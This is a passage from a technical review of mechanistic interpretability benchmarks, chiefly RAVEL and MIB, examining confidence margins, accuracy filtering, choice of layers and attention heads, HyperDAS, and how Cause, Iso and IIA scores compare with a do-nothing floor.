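For indirect object identification, *MIB* changes the names and the wording together. Mueller and colleagues collected 43 sentence templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places, and divided them into four non-overlapping groups for training, validation, the public test and a private test. If the groups are about equal, each has around 41 names and 11 templates. Success on this test is stronger evidence than success on either RAVEL split, but a failure could come from the new names or the new sentences.

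The other tasks offer less to hold out. Addition uses one- or two-digit numbers in six templates. The training examples probably include every number, so only the particular sums are new in the test. There are only 260 color questions, with 110 for training and 50 each for validation, the public test and the private test. They all follow the same sentence pattern, so the test cannot show whether a feature depends on that pattern. The public test has 1,188 questions for ARC (Easy) and 1,000 examples each for addition, city attributes and indirect object identification.

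### How much a score from 50 questions can vary

If a feature succeeds on a share p of all possible test items, its score on n independent items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. For p = 80%, this range extends 11.1 percentage points either side of p with 50 items and 2.5 with 1,000.

Interpretability papers often report scores without such a margin. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes reporting a margin with every such score, including interchange intervention accuracy. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any score between 0 and 1 and doesn't require an estimate of p. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true average. The table compares the two margins at 95% confidence, in percentage points.

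| Test items | p = 50% | p = 80% | p = 90% | Hoeffding, any p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 8.3 | 19.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

The standard-error formula wrongly gives a margin of zero for perfect scores. Asiaee also suggests exact binomial intervals for results that are either right or wrong. A score of 50 out of 50 has an interval from 93% to 100%, and 40 out of 50 has one from 66% to 90%.

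Two methods tested on the same questions can be compared more precisely question by question, as Asiaee recommends. Only the questions on which the methods disagree matter. If the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of six disagreements all favoring the same method would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%. With five disagreements, it would be 6%. On 50 questions, a method therefore needs a lead of at least six questions, or 12 points, to meet the usual 5% standard. On 1,000 questions, two methods that disagree on 100 of them need a lead of about 20 questions, or 2 points.

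Published averages don't include these disagreements, so for most gaps in MIB only a rough judgment is possible:

- **Color questions.** In Qwen-2.5, DAS, the neuron mask, the PCA mask and full copying score 99% or 100% for the answer position at their best layers, and the test cannot separate them. The same goes for the neuron mask's 84% and the PCA mask's 81% in Gemma-2. DAS's leads of 11 to 18 points in the averages over layers are more likely to be real.
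- **ARC (Easy).** In Llama-3.1, DAS averages 74% for the answer position and the PCA mask 72%. With at most 1,188 questions, this gap could be chance.
- **City attributes.** Neurons outscore SAE features by 1 to 4 points for every attribute in both models. For two scores near 55% on 1,000 items each, the margin on the difference is about 4.4 points if the items are unrelated, so none of these gaps is clear by itself. DAS leads the neurons by 4 to 9 points, which exceeds that margin in five of the six comparisons.

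Averaging over layers does not add much precision, because every layer is tested on the same questions. Choosing the best layer after seeing the test scores adds another error, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Asiaee describes a simple correction, which is to divide δ by the number of candidates. For 32 layers, this widens the Hoeffding margin from 19 to 27 points with 50 items, and from 4.3 to 6.0 points with 1,000.

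### Many pairs from a few entities

All these margins assume that the test items are independent draws from the population of interest. The pairs used in interchange interventions are seldom independent, because the same city, template or question appears in many of them. RAVEL's Entity test for cities has about 15,000 pairs, but if the 800 filtered cities are spread evenly over the splits, only about 200 are test cities, and each is the base input in about 75 pairs.

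If the results of two pairs with the same base city have a correlation of ρ, and each base city appears in m pairs, then n pairs carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a modest ρ of 0.1, the 15,000 pairs are equivalent to about 1,800, and the margin of error at p = 50% grows from 0.8 to 2.3 points. This calculation ignores correlation between pairs that share a counterfactual city or a template. The Context test has about 33,000 city pairs but few templates, which limits what it can show about new wording. Repeatedly resampling whole cities or whole templates and recomputing the score each time would give a better estimate of the margin.

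The color questions have the same problem on a smaller scale. Each appears in up to three kinds of pair, so the 122 usable pairs for Gemma-2 contain at most 50 different base questions.

RAVEL's table reports single runs, so it also doesn't show how much each method's score varies from the randomness in fitting it. In Muratore and Mathis's experiments, DAS varied by 0.9 points between runs. If RAVEL's methods vary as much, a gap like the 0.2 points between the SAE and RLAP on new entities is too small to show which method is better.

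Researchers also often check results during an evaluation and stop once they look good. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow for this, so Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that are valid at every sample size at once. The simplest ones are wide. After 5,000 interventions their margin is 4.6 points either way, compared with 1.9 for an ordinary interval. A version that adapts to the observed variance is much narrower. Asiaee tried both on GPT-2 Small by restoring groups of 3 to 13 attention heads that earlier work had linked to indirect object identification. The groups recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the model's normal preference for the right name. After 2,000 interventions, the margin was about 7 points with the simple method and 0.5 with the adaptive one.

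Asiaee did not apply these tools to RAVEL or MIB. They also would not help with a badly chosen set of pairs, because the interval applies only to the kind of intervention the researcher sampled. In one of Asiaee's experiments on a small image classifier, a compressed version of the network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each internal coordinate had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%, and both figures can have narrow intervals.

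### Testing only on what the model gets right

Both suites also filter their data by the language model's accuracy. A swap cannot make the model answer "Japan" if the model gets Tokyo's country wrong to begin with, so without a filter, a method would lose points for the model's errors. Huang and colleagues add that different methods may behave differently on wrong answers, and that filtering removes this complication.

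They kept the entities that Llama2-7B handled best across all templates, and the templates that it handled best across all entities.

| Entity type | Entities kept | Templates kept | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 800 of 3,552 | 90 of 150 | 97.1% |
| Nobel laureate | 600 of 928 | 60 of 100 | 94.3% |
| Verb | 600 of 986 | 40 of 60 | 95.1% |
| Physical object | 400 of 563 | 40 of 60 | 94.3% |
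| Occupation | 400 of 799 | 30 of 50 | 96.4% |

Latitudes and longitudes count as correct if they are within 2 degrees, and Huang and colleagues judged definitions and job duties by hand. The filter works on averages, so 3% to 6% of the model's answers are still wrong. Even a swap that made the model treat Paris exactly like Tokyo would fall short of a perfect Cause score by about that much, which is small compared with most gaps between methods.

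*MIB* requires the model to answer both prompts of each pair correctly, a stricter filter that also removes some lucky guesses. Gemma-2 answers 79% of the ARC (Easy) test questions correctly. If it could reliably answer some questions and picked evenly at random among the four options on the rest, it would reliably answer 72% and get another 7% right by chance, which is about one in eleven of its correct answers. Few of those guesses would be right again on a second version of the question with the options moved and relabeled.

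Filtering by accuracy limits the results to prompts the model answers correctly. Over three quarters of RAVEL's cities are missing from the Llama2-7B data, and those that remain are presumably the better known ones. A country feature that works for them may not work for towns the model has learned little about. Filtering also removes the wrong answers, which researchers need to determine whether a feature tracks the correct answer or the model's output. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining model failures as a possible extension of MIB.

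Filtering also leaves each language model with its own set of test examples. The table shows accuracy on ARC (Easy) with the original questions and with three kinds of counterfactual. The last column gives the possible range for the share of usable pairs when both the position and the letters change. This share is at most the lower of the accuracies on the original questions and on those counterfactuals, and at least their sum minus 100%.

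| Model | Original | New position | New letters | Both changed | Usable pairs, both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 93% | 93% | 86% | 85% | 78–85% |
| Gemma-2 | 79% | 78% | 57% | 55% | 34–55% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 73% | 73% | 26% | 22% | 0–22% |

For these pairs, the filter keeps at least 920 of the 1,188 test questions for Llama-3.1 but only about 400 to 650 for Gemma-2. DAS's average score for the answer position is 76% in Gemma-2 and 74% in Llama-3.1, but Gemma-2's test is missing the questions that are hard for it, so the higher score doesn't show that the variable is easier to find in Gemma-2. Addition has a similar imbalance, with Llama-3.1 answering 96% of the sums correctly and Gemma-2 only 65%. If Gemma-2 makes most of its mistakes when there is a carry, the filter removes many of the sums that are most useful for finding the carry variable.

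Comparisons between methods on the same model avoid this problem because every method is tested on the same filtered pairs. To compare models, a researcher could use only the pairs that all of them answer correctly. But with 50 color questions and Qwen-2.5's 52% accuracy on random letters, that would leave at most 26 pairs that change only the letters.

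## Which layers, token positions and attention heads are searched

A localization method has to intervene on activations at particular sites in the model. A 32-layer model has 640 residual-stream activations for a 20-token prompt, one per layer and token, and the country Paris is in may be easy to isolate in some of them and absent from others. Fitting every method at all 640 would take a lot of compute, so the suites try only a few sites and then summarize each method's results in one or two numbers. Either choice, of sites or of summary, can change which method scores best.

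### The sites in each suite

Huang and colleagues tried one token position, the last token of the entity's name, in each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers. The tokenizer splits "Paris" into two tokens, for instance, so they intervened on the second, "is". They chose this position because earlier studies suggest that the model gathers information about an entity there. For each method, they reported the highest Disentangle score on the test data. Even this search requires 736 fits for a method that treats each of RAVEL's 23 attributes separately. They describe the restriction as a simplification for establishing baselines and expect the best methods to use other tokens too.

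*MIB* tries two token positions in every layer, except for indirect object identification (IOI).

| Task | Sites tried |
|---|---|
| Color questions, ARC (Easy) | Last token of the prompt, letter of the correct option |
| Two-digit addition | Last token of the prompt, last token of the second number |
| City attributes | Last token of the prompt, last token of the city's name |
| IOI | Outputs of four attention heads in GPT-2 Small |

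For each layer, Mueller and colleagues keep the token position with the higher score. They report the mean of these scores across layers and the score of the best layer. Other researchers' submissions may use any token. Arad and colleagues explain that a submission can include a script that picks the token for each prompt.

The letter of the correct option is an unusual site because finding it requires knowing the right answer. The model processes tokens from left to right, so in a line such as "D. brown", the activation at "D" can encode the letter and its place in the list, but not yet whether the option is correct, except by elimination when it is the last one. Copying a new letter into that activation in an early layer probably has much the same effect as relabeling the option in the prompt. If the intervention succeeds, it is evidence that the model later uses the label from this position,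 but the researcher has already supplied the information about which option is right by choosing the site.

### Choosing a site on the test data

Both suites pick the best site using the same scores they report, so those scores are too high on average. Suppose a method has a true accuracy of 80% in all 32 layers. With 50 independent test items, each layer's measured score has a standard error of 5.7 points. If the errors were also independent across layers, the highest of the 32 scores would be about two standard errors too high, or about 92%. With 1,000 items, it would be less than 3 points too high.

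In practice, the excess is smaller because every layer is tested on the same questions and some layers are clearly worse than others. But it is larger for a method that works about equally well in many layers than for one that works in only one, because the first method has more chances of a lucky score.

MIB's mean over layers has a milder form of the same error because it takes the higher score from two token positions at each layer. If the two positions were equally good and their errors independent, this choice would add about 3 points with 50 items and less than 1 point with 1,000. Choosing the layer and token position on validation data, then scoring only that site on the test data, would fix both errors. MIB supplies validation data for every task, but the color questions have only 50 validation items, so the choice of site would be noisy for that task.

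### The best layer or the mean over layers

For the answer token in MIB's multiple-choice tasks, the result depends heavily on whether one averages accuracy over layers or takes the best layer. The table gives the mean, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | ARC (Easy), Gemma-2 | ARC (Easy), Llama-3.1 | Colors, Gemma-2 | Colors, Llama-3.1 | Colors, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (94) | 88 (99) | 95 (97) | 94 (100) | 86 (95) |
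| Mask on neurons | 82 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (99) | 86 (100) | 46 (94) |
| Mask on PCA | 78 (98) | 84 (100) | 57 (96) | 65 (99) | 22 (76) |
| Mask on SAE | 70 (89) | 74 (94) | 73 (90) | 80 (99) | not tested |
| Full vector | 63 (100) | 68 (100) | 61 (100) | 77 (100) | 35 (99) |

In all five columns, DAS has the highest mean, and full copying has the highest best-layer score, sometimes tied with other methods. On ARC with Gemma-2, switching from the mean to the best layer moves DAS from first to fourth and full copying from last to first.

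At the last token of the last layer, full copying has to produce the counterfactual input's answer, because the model only normalizes the activation h there and multiplies it by a fixed matrix U:

scores for the next token = U · norm(h)

This step uses nothing else from the prompt, so replacing h(b) with h(c) gives exactly the same scores as the counterfactual run, whatever the model's internal mechanism.

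DAS is at a disadvantage at this site because MIB limits its feature for the answer token to half of the dimensions. The other half still comes from the base input and can shift the output towards the original answer. A mask on neurons has no such limit and can copy nearly the whole activation. The best-layer ranking for this variable therefore mostly measures how much of the activation a method can copy.

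Most other variables have no such shortcut at the last layer. DAS leads or ties for the lead on the answer position and the city attributes, by both mean and best-layer score. The ranking of the other methods depends more on which score is used. For a city's language in Llama-3.1, for example, the SAE mask averages 55% and full copying 47%, but both score 57% at their best layers.

The best layer's score shows whether a method can isolate the variable anywhere in the model, which matters to a researcher who wants one good site and has the resources to search for it. The mean across layers is the method's expected score in a layer picked at random. Methods like DAS do well on the mean because they separate the answer token from other information in nearly every layer.

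However, the mean score across layers also depends on how many layers contain the variable. For MIB's answer-position variable, a swap that does nothing scores 33%. If only 10 of Gemma-2's 26 layers contained this variable, a method that found it perfectly in those 10 and had no effect elsewhere would average 59%. Another method could average more by producing the predicted outputs in layers that don't contain the variable.

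Tanyel and Ayvaz provide evidence that DAS can gain accuracy in this way. They examined 16,489 cases inside the network in which the effect of DAS was significantly larger than the full-copying reference. In 8,800 of these cases, DAS was also significantly more accurate than full copying at the same place, with a median accuracy of 33% against 16%. It was significantly less accurate in only 30. At the point where the network computes its output, full copying reproduces the network's own accuracy on the counterfactual inputs. Its median accuracy there was between 93% and 97%, depending on the model, compared with between 96% and 100% for DAS trained with the usual cross-entropy loss.

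A method that beats the network at the output has presumably learned to correct some of the network's mistakes. MIB filters out those mistakes, so DAS can't show this advantage in the last layer, but it could still benefit in earlier ones. Some of DAS's lead over full copying in those earlier layers may be legitimate, because copying a whole activation also copies information that interferes with the answer. The mean over layers doesn't show which of these produced a high score. A plot of accuracy by layer and token, with full copying and a no-edit control at each site, would at least show where the lead arises.

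### City attributes separate in the middle layers

A score from one layer can also mislead readers about the language model. In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues took the country features that MDAS learned at different layers of Llama2-7B and tested them on cities outside the training set. The features from the early layers did not transfer to these cities, so swapping them seldom changed the country. From layer 8 onwards, swaps changed it fairly often. The Iso score, which measures how well a swap spares the other attributes, rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the average of Cause and Iso reached its maximum.

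With the same training data, MDAS results suggest that the model stores a city's country separately from other information at layer 16 but not at layer 8. Huang and colleagues interpret this as the model gradually separating the attributes. One plausible mechanism is that early layers mainly identify the city, and later ones retrieve facts about it into directions that work for every city. If so, MDAS finds no general country feature in the first few layers because none exists there, rather than because the method is weak.

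The best token position also changes with depth. Later layers move the relevant information from the city's name to the end of the prompt. RAVEL searches only the name, so a method's score in a late layer may fall because the model no longer reads the attribute from there. MIB's second token position covers this case, which is one reason its averages over layers are not comparable with layer-by-layer results from RAVEL.

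### Four attention heads inherited from earlier work

IOI is the only task for which MIB's baselines search attention heads instead of the residual stream, and they search only four. The heads come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". GPT-2 Small assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

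Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first found heads that attend to an earlier name and copy it to the output, which they called Name Mover Heads. They then looked for other heads that influence what the Name Mover Heads attend to. For one head at a time, they replaced its direct contribution to the Name Mover Heads' queries, the vectors that determine what a head attends to, with the value from a sentence containing three unrelated names. The replacement clearly reduced the model's preference for "Mary" for four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (7.3 is head 3 of layer 7, with both numbered from zero). These heads attend mainly to the second "John" and reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to the first.

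The four heads carry two signals, one for which name occurs twice and one for where that name first occurs. To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues copied the outputs of all four heads from sentences with rearranged names. They measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. It was 3.55 without an edit, 1.77 when only the name signal pointed to the other person, −0.99 when only the position signal did, and −3.16 when both did. The two effects are roughly additive, and the position signal has the larger one.

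Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment on their own sentences and fitted a linear equation, which became the causal model:

logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × token

Position is 1 if the signal matches the base input and −1 if it doesn't. Token is coded the same way for the name. Without an intervention, the equation gives 0.048 + 2.005 + 0.768 = 2.821, which corresponds to odds of about 17 to 1 for the right name.

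The name-swap pairs test whether a method can change one signal without the other. In the base sentence above, the repeated name is John, which comes second in the opening clause. The table gives the equation's predictions for three rearrangements.

| Counterfactual input | Repeated name and position | Copying the position | Copying the name | Copying both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | John, first | −1.189 | 2.821 | −1.189 |
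| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Mary, second | 2.821 | 1.285 | 1.285 |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Mary, first | −1.189 | 1.285 | −2.725 |

If a method has found the position, copying its feature in the last row should leave the name signal at John and change the position signal from second to first. The predicted difference is 0.048 − 2.005 + 0.768 = −1.189, so the model should now prefer "John" by about 3.3 to 1. If the measured difference is −0.2, the squared error for this pair is (−0.2 + 1.189)², or 0.98. If the feature had also carried the name, the result would have been nearer to −2.725. A method's score is its mean squared error over many pairs, so lower is better.

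An accuracy score would not work for the name signal because the equation predicts a positive difference whether the researcher copies the name (1.285) or does nothing (2.821). The model should therefore choose the same word in both cases, and only the size of the difference should change.

| Method | Error for position | Error for name |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Mask on neurons | 2.22 | 2.35 |
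| Mask on PCA | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Full vector | 2.45 | 2.82 |

DAS has the lowest error for both variables, but the three methods that select features are almost tied on position. MIB doesn't report the error for an unedited model, so the numbers are hard to judge. If the three kinds of pair have equal weight and the model follows the equation exactly, the unedited model would have an error of 10.7 for position and 1.6 for the name. Real sentences scatter around the equation, which adds to both figures. All four methods therefore do far better than no edit on position, but may do little or no better on the name.

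For position, most of the improvement comes from intervening on these heads at all. Copying their whole outputs lowers the error from an estimated 10.7 to 2.45, and DAS lowers it only a little further, to 2.20.

### The search over subsets of heads

Full copying can't separate two signals inside one head, but it can assign different heads to different signals, so Mueller and colleagues tried subsets of the four heads for each variable. These are the errors for the single heads and the sets of three.

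| Heads copied | Error for position | Error for name |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | 12.03 | 4.07 |
| 7.9 | 7.90 | 2.80 |
| 8.6 | 5.81 | 4.21 |
| 8.10 | 7.28 | 2.82 |
| All but 7.3 | 2.90 | 10.20 |
| All but 7.9 | 2.52 | 8.08 |
| All but 8.6 | 3.08 | 6.79 |
| All but 8.10 | 2.45 | 6.83 |

The position is assigned to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the name to head 8.10. Head 7.9 has a slightly lower error for the name than head 8.10 (2.80 against 2.82), but it is already in the position's set. The choice of heads changes the error for position by almost 10 points, while switching from full copying to DAS changes it by 0.25.

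It is too early to conclude from the assignment that the heads have separate roles. Copying any three of them reproduces most of the position effect, so head 8.10 must carry position information too. For the name, single heads do best. Larger sets do much worse because they also transfer the strong position signal, which moves the output away from the prediction. A single head may have a low error for the name partly because copying it changes the output so little.

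The model also holds the position outside the four heads. Wang and colleagues traced the signal back to earlier heads, which act at the second occurrence of the repeated name. Copying those heads' outputs from sentences with a different position reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as copying the four later heads' outputs did. Copying them from sentences with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. So the earlier heads appear to carry the position and almost no information about the name. That would make them a promising site for a method that has to isolate the position, but a search confined to the four inherited heads excludes them.

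The model may represent the name's position by the distance between its two occurrences, rather than as "first or second". When Wang and colleagues copied the four heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance, the logit difference hardly changed. They expect most of the signal to be about that distance.

A search that removes sites one at a time and ranks them by the resulting damage could miss sites that the model normally uses. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

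MIB's baselines for IOI cover only GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues invited others to look for the corresponding heads in the three larger models, but Arad and colleagues report that nobody submitted an IOI entry to the causal-variable track of the 2025 competition.

### Learning where to intervene

An alternative to trying sites one by one is to train a network to choose them. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, did this for token positions in RAVEL, using Llama3-8B. HyperDAS is a hypernetwork, a network whose output configures an operation on another network. Here it configures an interchange intervention in a layer that the researcher has fixed in advance:

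1. The hypernetwork reads a description such as "the country of a city", along with the language model's activations on both prompts.
2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a counterfactual token, as well as the option of leaving each base token alone.
3. It adjusts a shared 128-dimensional subspace for the attribute and the prompts at hand. To do so, it produces a vector v and multiplies the subspace's directions by I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv), a reflection that keeps them perpendicular.
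4. It copies the subspace from the chosen counterfactual tokens into their partners in the base input.

For example, given the base prompt "Vienna is in" and the counterfactual prompt "I love Paris", the method might pair "nna" with "Paris", and the model should answer "France". During training, a base token can receive a blend of several counterfactual tokens, because the choice must be smooth for gradient descent to work. At test time, each token can be paired with at most one token from the other prompt.

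The comparison method, MDAS, always intervenes on the last token of the entity's name. For each version, Sun and colleagues report the average of the Cause and Iso scores at the best layer between 10 and 15.

| Method | City | Laureate | Occupation | Object | Verb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 66.9 | 74.8 | 69.4 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS | 82.4 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 84.7 |
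| HyperDAS, symmetric | 83.9 | 73.8 | 68.1 | 96.2 | 62.6 | 76.9 |

HyperDAS scores almost 9 points higher than MDAS on average, mostly because of its lead on cities and verbs. This result uses a separate hypernetwork for each entity type. A single hypernetwork trained on all five types scores 80.7.

If a concept is stored at a certain token, reading it and overwriting it should involve the same token. For three-token city names, however, the main version reads from the last token in at least 95% of cases but usually writes to the one before. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a symmetric version that randomly exchanges the roles of the two prompts when it scores a pairing, which pushes it to treat them alike. It does slightly better than the main version on cities and objects but 33 points worse on verbs, which lowers its average almost to that of MDAS. A single symmetric hypernetwork that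 handles all five types scores 54.8. Its swaps change between 2% and 22% of the answers they should change, so it has mostly learned to leave answers as they are.

The city results also make it unclear how much of the improvement comes from finding better tokens. The symmetric version of HyperDAS consistently favors the last token of the city name in both prompts, where MDAS also intervenes, yet scores 17 points higher. Much of that difference probably comes from the subspace, which HyperDAS can adjust to each pair of prompts, whereas MDAS uses the same one for every city. Testing MDAS with a brute-force search over tokens and HyperDAS with a fixed token would separate the two explanations.

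The main worry about HyperDAS is that this flexibility might let it add information to the language model instead of finding what is there. In RAVEL, an intervention should change the model's answer only if the base prompt asks about the target attribute. Sun and colleagues point out that a hypernetwork that can see the question could intervene only when it asks about that attribute, and so score well on Iso without isolating anything. They prevented this by hiding the part of the base prompt that names the attribute from the hypernetwork.

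The pairing of tokens can also go wrong without lowering the training score. Three versions with different penalties on one-to-many pairings all scored about 94% on occupations when they could blend tokens. Without a penalty, the hypernetwork copied the last token of the name into most of the base sentence. With too large a penalty, it blended all the activations and failed completely once each token could have only one partner. A high score with blended tokens is therefore not evidence that the method has located anything.

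Even with the final restriction, HyperDAS intervenes on more than one token 53% of the time, so it can change more of the model's state than MDAS. It also needs about 2.4 times as much computation for one attribute. But its memory use doesn't grow with the number of attributes, and for all 23 it needs 68 gigabytes, compared with 110 for MDAS. Like DAS, it can find only linear features.

Sun and colleagues examined which tokens HyperDAS selects for cities in layers 7, 15 and 29. In all three layers, it usually read from the city's name in the counterfactual input, but the tokens it wrote to in the base input changed with depth. In layer 7 it wrote to seemingly arbitrary tokens, often the marker that begins the text. In layer 15 it wrote to the city's name, and in layer 29 it often wrote to punctuation in prompts formatted like data files. The late shift likely occurs because the name still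 contains the attribute in layer 29, but the model has too few layers left to carry a change from there to the output. If so, HyperDAS would have to read and write at different tokens to change the answer, but a successful swap would no longer show that the model itself uses the information at the token HyperDAS reads from.

Muratore and Mathis, reviewing this line of work in November 2026, still cite HyperDAS for automating the search over token positions. They also list an earlier variant of DAS that learns the size of the subspace. Their own contribution changes the source of the training labels and leaves the search for a site as it was. Layers are still chosen by trial and error, even in HyperDAS, which must be retrained for each layer.

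## How interventions are turned into a score

Each swap at a chosen site produces one output, and a suite reduces thousands of these outputs to a single number for each method. RAVEL and MIB both count how often the output is correct. For city attributes, the swap should change the answer to only some of the prompts, so a method can get part of its score by leaving the model's answers unchanged.

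### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Huang and colleagues define three scores for the feature that a method offers for an attribute A, such as continent:

Cause(A) = share of swaps on prompts about A that produce the counterfactual entity's value of A

Iso(A) = average, over every other attribute A*, of the share of swaps on prompts about A* that produce the base entity's value of A*

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

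They average Disentangle over the attributes of an entity type and then over the five types.

Huang and colleagues' released code stores two expected outputs with each pair of base and counterfactual inputs. In their example, the base input is "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in", and the counterfactual is a Wikipedia fragment that ends in "southern Vancouver". The right output is "Canada" if the feature is meant to hold the country, and "Japan" if it is meant to hold any other attribute. The Wikipedia sentence continues with "Island", so a feature that merely carried the next word would give the wrong output in both cases.

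Here is an invented set of eight swaps with a feature that a method offers for the continent.

| Base city | Counterfactual city | Prompt asks for | Right output | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Tokyo | Continent | Asia | Asia |
| Cairo | Lima | Continent | South America | South America |
| Lima | Paris | Continent | Europe | South America |
| Tokyo | Cairo | Continent | Africa | Asia |
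| Paris | Tokyo | Country | France | Japan |
| Cairo | Lima | Country | Egypt | Egypt |
| Lima | Paris | Language | Spanish | Spanish |
| Tokyo | Cairo | Language | Japanese | Japanese |

Two of the four continent prompts have the right output, so Cause is 50%. The swaps preserved the country in one of two cases and the language in both, so Iso is the average of 50% and 100%, or 75%. Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso, or 62.5%.

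### Accuracy and the mix of prompts

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) has no separate halves and is just the share of right outputs over all swaps. The invented table has five out of eight, so its IIA is also 62.5%. The two scores agree because half of the prompts ask about the continent and the rest are evenly divided between the other attributes. If a share p of the prompts asks about the target attribute, and the others appear equally often, then

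IIA = p × Cause + (1 − p) × Iso

*MIB* uses IIA for city attributes. Half of its base prompts ask about the attribute that the swap should change, so its IIA is nearly a Disentangle score. The main difference is that MIB has only two other attributes to preserve, while RAVEL has five.

### What a method scores by doing nothing

If a method selects an empty feature, swapping it doesn't change the model's output. On RAVEL, Iso then equals the model's accuracy, which is 97.1% on the filtered city data, and Cause is close to zero. Disentangle, the mean of the two, is therefore about 48.6% for cities and averages 47.7% across all five entity types. This floor is derived from the definitions and is not a published result.

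Copying everything about the counterfactual entity has the opposite effect, with high Cause and low Iso, and the average is again about half. More generally, suppose that a swap treats all attributes alike. It transfers the counterfactual entity's value in a share s of cases, leaves the base entity's value in a share r, and produces some third answer in a share o. Cause is then s and Iso is r, so

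Disentangle = (s + r)/2 = (1 − o)/2

Without any ability to separate attributes, a method can reach at most 50%, and every third answer pushes it lower.

Pairs in which both entities have the same value for the target attribute can raise the score of an intervention that does nothing. With random pairing and k possible values, at least 1/k of the pairs share a value, and more do if some values are more common than others. RAVEL's physical objects have four sizes (mm, cm, m and km), so if such pairs count, doing nothing should earn a Cause score of at least 25% for size.

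RAVEL's documentation doesn't specify whether they count. According to the *Dataset Card for RAVEL*, the released data store entities and prompt templates separately, so anyone who builds a new version has to form the pairs and make this choice again.

In the original version, Huang and colleagues almost certainly kept pairs with equal values out of the Cause score, at least for object size. On that attribute, the published Cause and Iso scores are 2.0% and 98.0% for DBM, and 3.0% and 95.0% for the SAE. Both methods leave almost everything unchanged, yet their Cause scores are far below 25%.

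MIB evidently includes them, since Muratore and Mathis's random subspaces, which have almost no effect, score 11 points higher for continent than for country. RAVEL's floor is about the same for every attribute.

The 47.7% floor for RAVEL may be slightly low. A few of the published Iso scores exceed the model's average accuracy, with one as high as 98.6%, so the model probably makes fewer mistakes on some of the test prompts than on the data as a whole. The true floor could be as high as 49% or 50%.

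### RAVEL's scores against the floor

In RAVEL's overall results on new entities, the full-vector baseline scores 40.5 and PCA 39.5, both well below the floor. If copying the full vector affects all attributes equally, the formula above gives a share of third answers of 19% (1 − 2 × 0.405). The model's ordinary errors account for about 5 of those 19 points. One likely reason for the rest is that many names have several tokens and the swap replaces only the activation at the last one, which leaves the model with parts of two names.

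The SAE's score of 47.7 is the average of 48.6 on new entities and 46.8 on new prompts. This average hides some differences between entity types. For each type, the table compares the Disentangle score on new entities with half of the model's accuracy.

| Entity type | Doing nothing | PCA | SAE | RLAP | DBM | MDBM | DAS | MDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 48.6 | 38.7 | 52.8 | 48.9 | 56.8 | 61.8 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
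| Nobel laureate | 47.2 | 36.0 | 48.2 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 60.8 |
| Verb | 47.6 | 41.3 | 48.1 | 41.9 | 43.4 | 47.1 | 51.8 | 49.5 |
| Physical object | 47.2 | 43.3 | 52.7 | 50.6 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| Occupation | 48.2 | 38.1 | 41.1 | 46.9 | 48.3 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 56.0 |

MDAS scores 25 points above the floor for cities but only 2 points above it for verbs, where the best method, DAS, scores 4 points above it. The SAE scores slightly higher than doing nothing for cities and objects, but lower by a larger margin for occupations.

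The floor also affects which method ranks first. Swaps almost never change a new laureate's birth year correctly. DBM succeeds in 0.3% of cases and DAS in 2.3%. But DBM leaves the other attributes unchanged 98.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for DAS, so DBM scores 49.5 and DAS 37.5. DBM has the highest score of the seven methods in the table for this attribute because it changes the least. Award year follows the same pattern, with 46.3 for DBM and 31.1 for DAS.

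DBM outscores DAS on laureates only because of these two attributes. On the other three (country of birth, field and gender), DAS averages 69.6 and DBM 64.5. A fairer comparison would report the two years separately, as attributes for which neither method can find a general feature.

### MIB's city scores against the floor

For the country variable in Gemma-2, MIB's methods have the following accuracies, averaged over layers.

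| Method | Accuracy | Compared with the random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 57 | 6 to 7 points above |
| Mask on neurons | 53 | 2 to 3 points above |
| Mask on SAE | 49 | 1 to 2 points below |
| Full vector | 49 | 1 to 2 points below |
| Mask on PCA | 47 | 3 to 4 points below |

Only DAS and the neuron mask do better than not intervening. For the language variable in Llama-3.1, the SAE mask only matches the random subspace, and full copying scores well below both.

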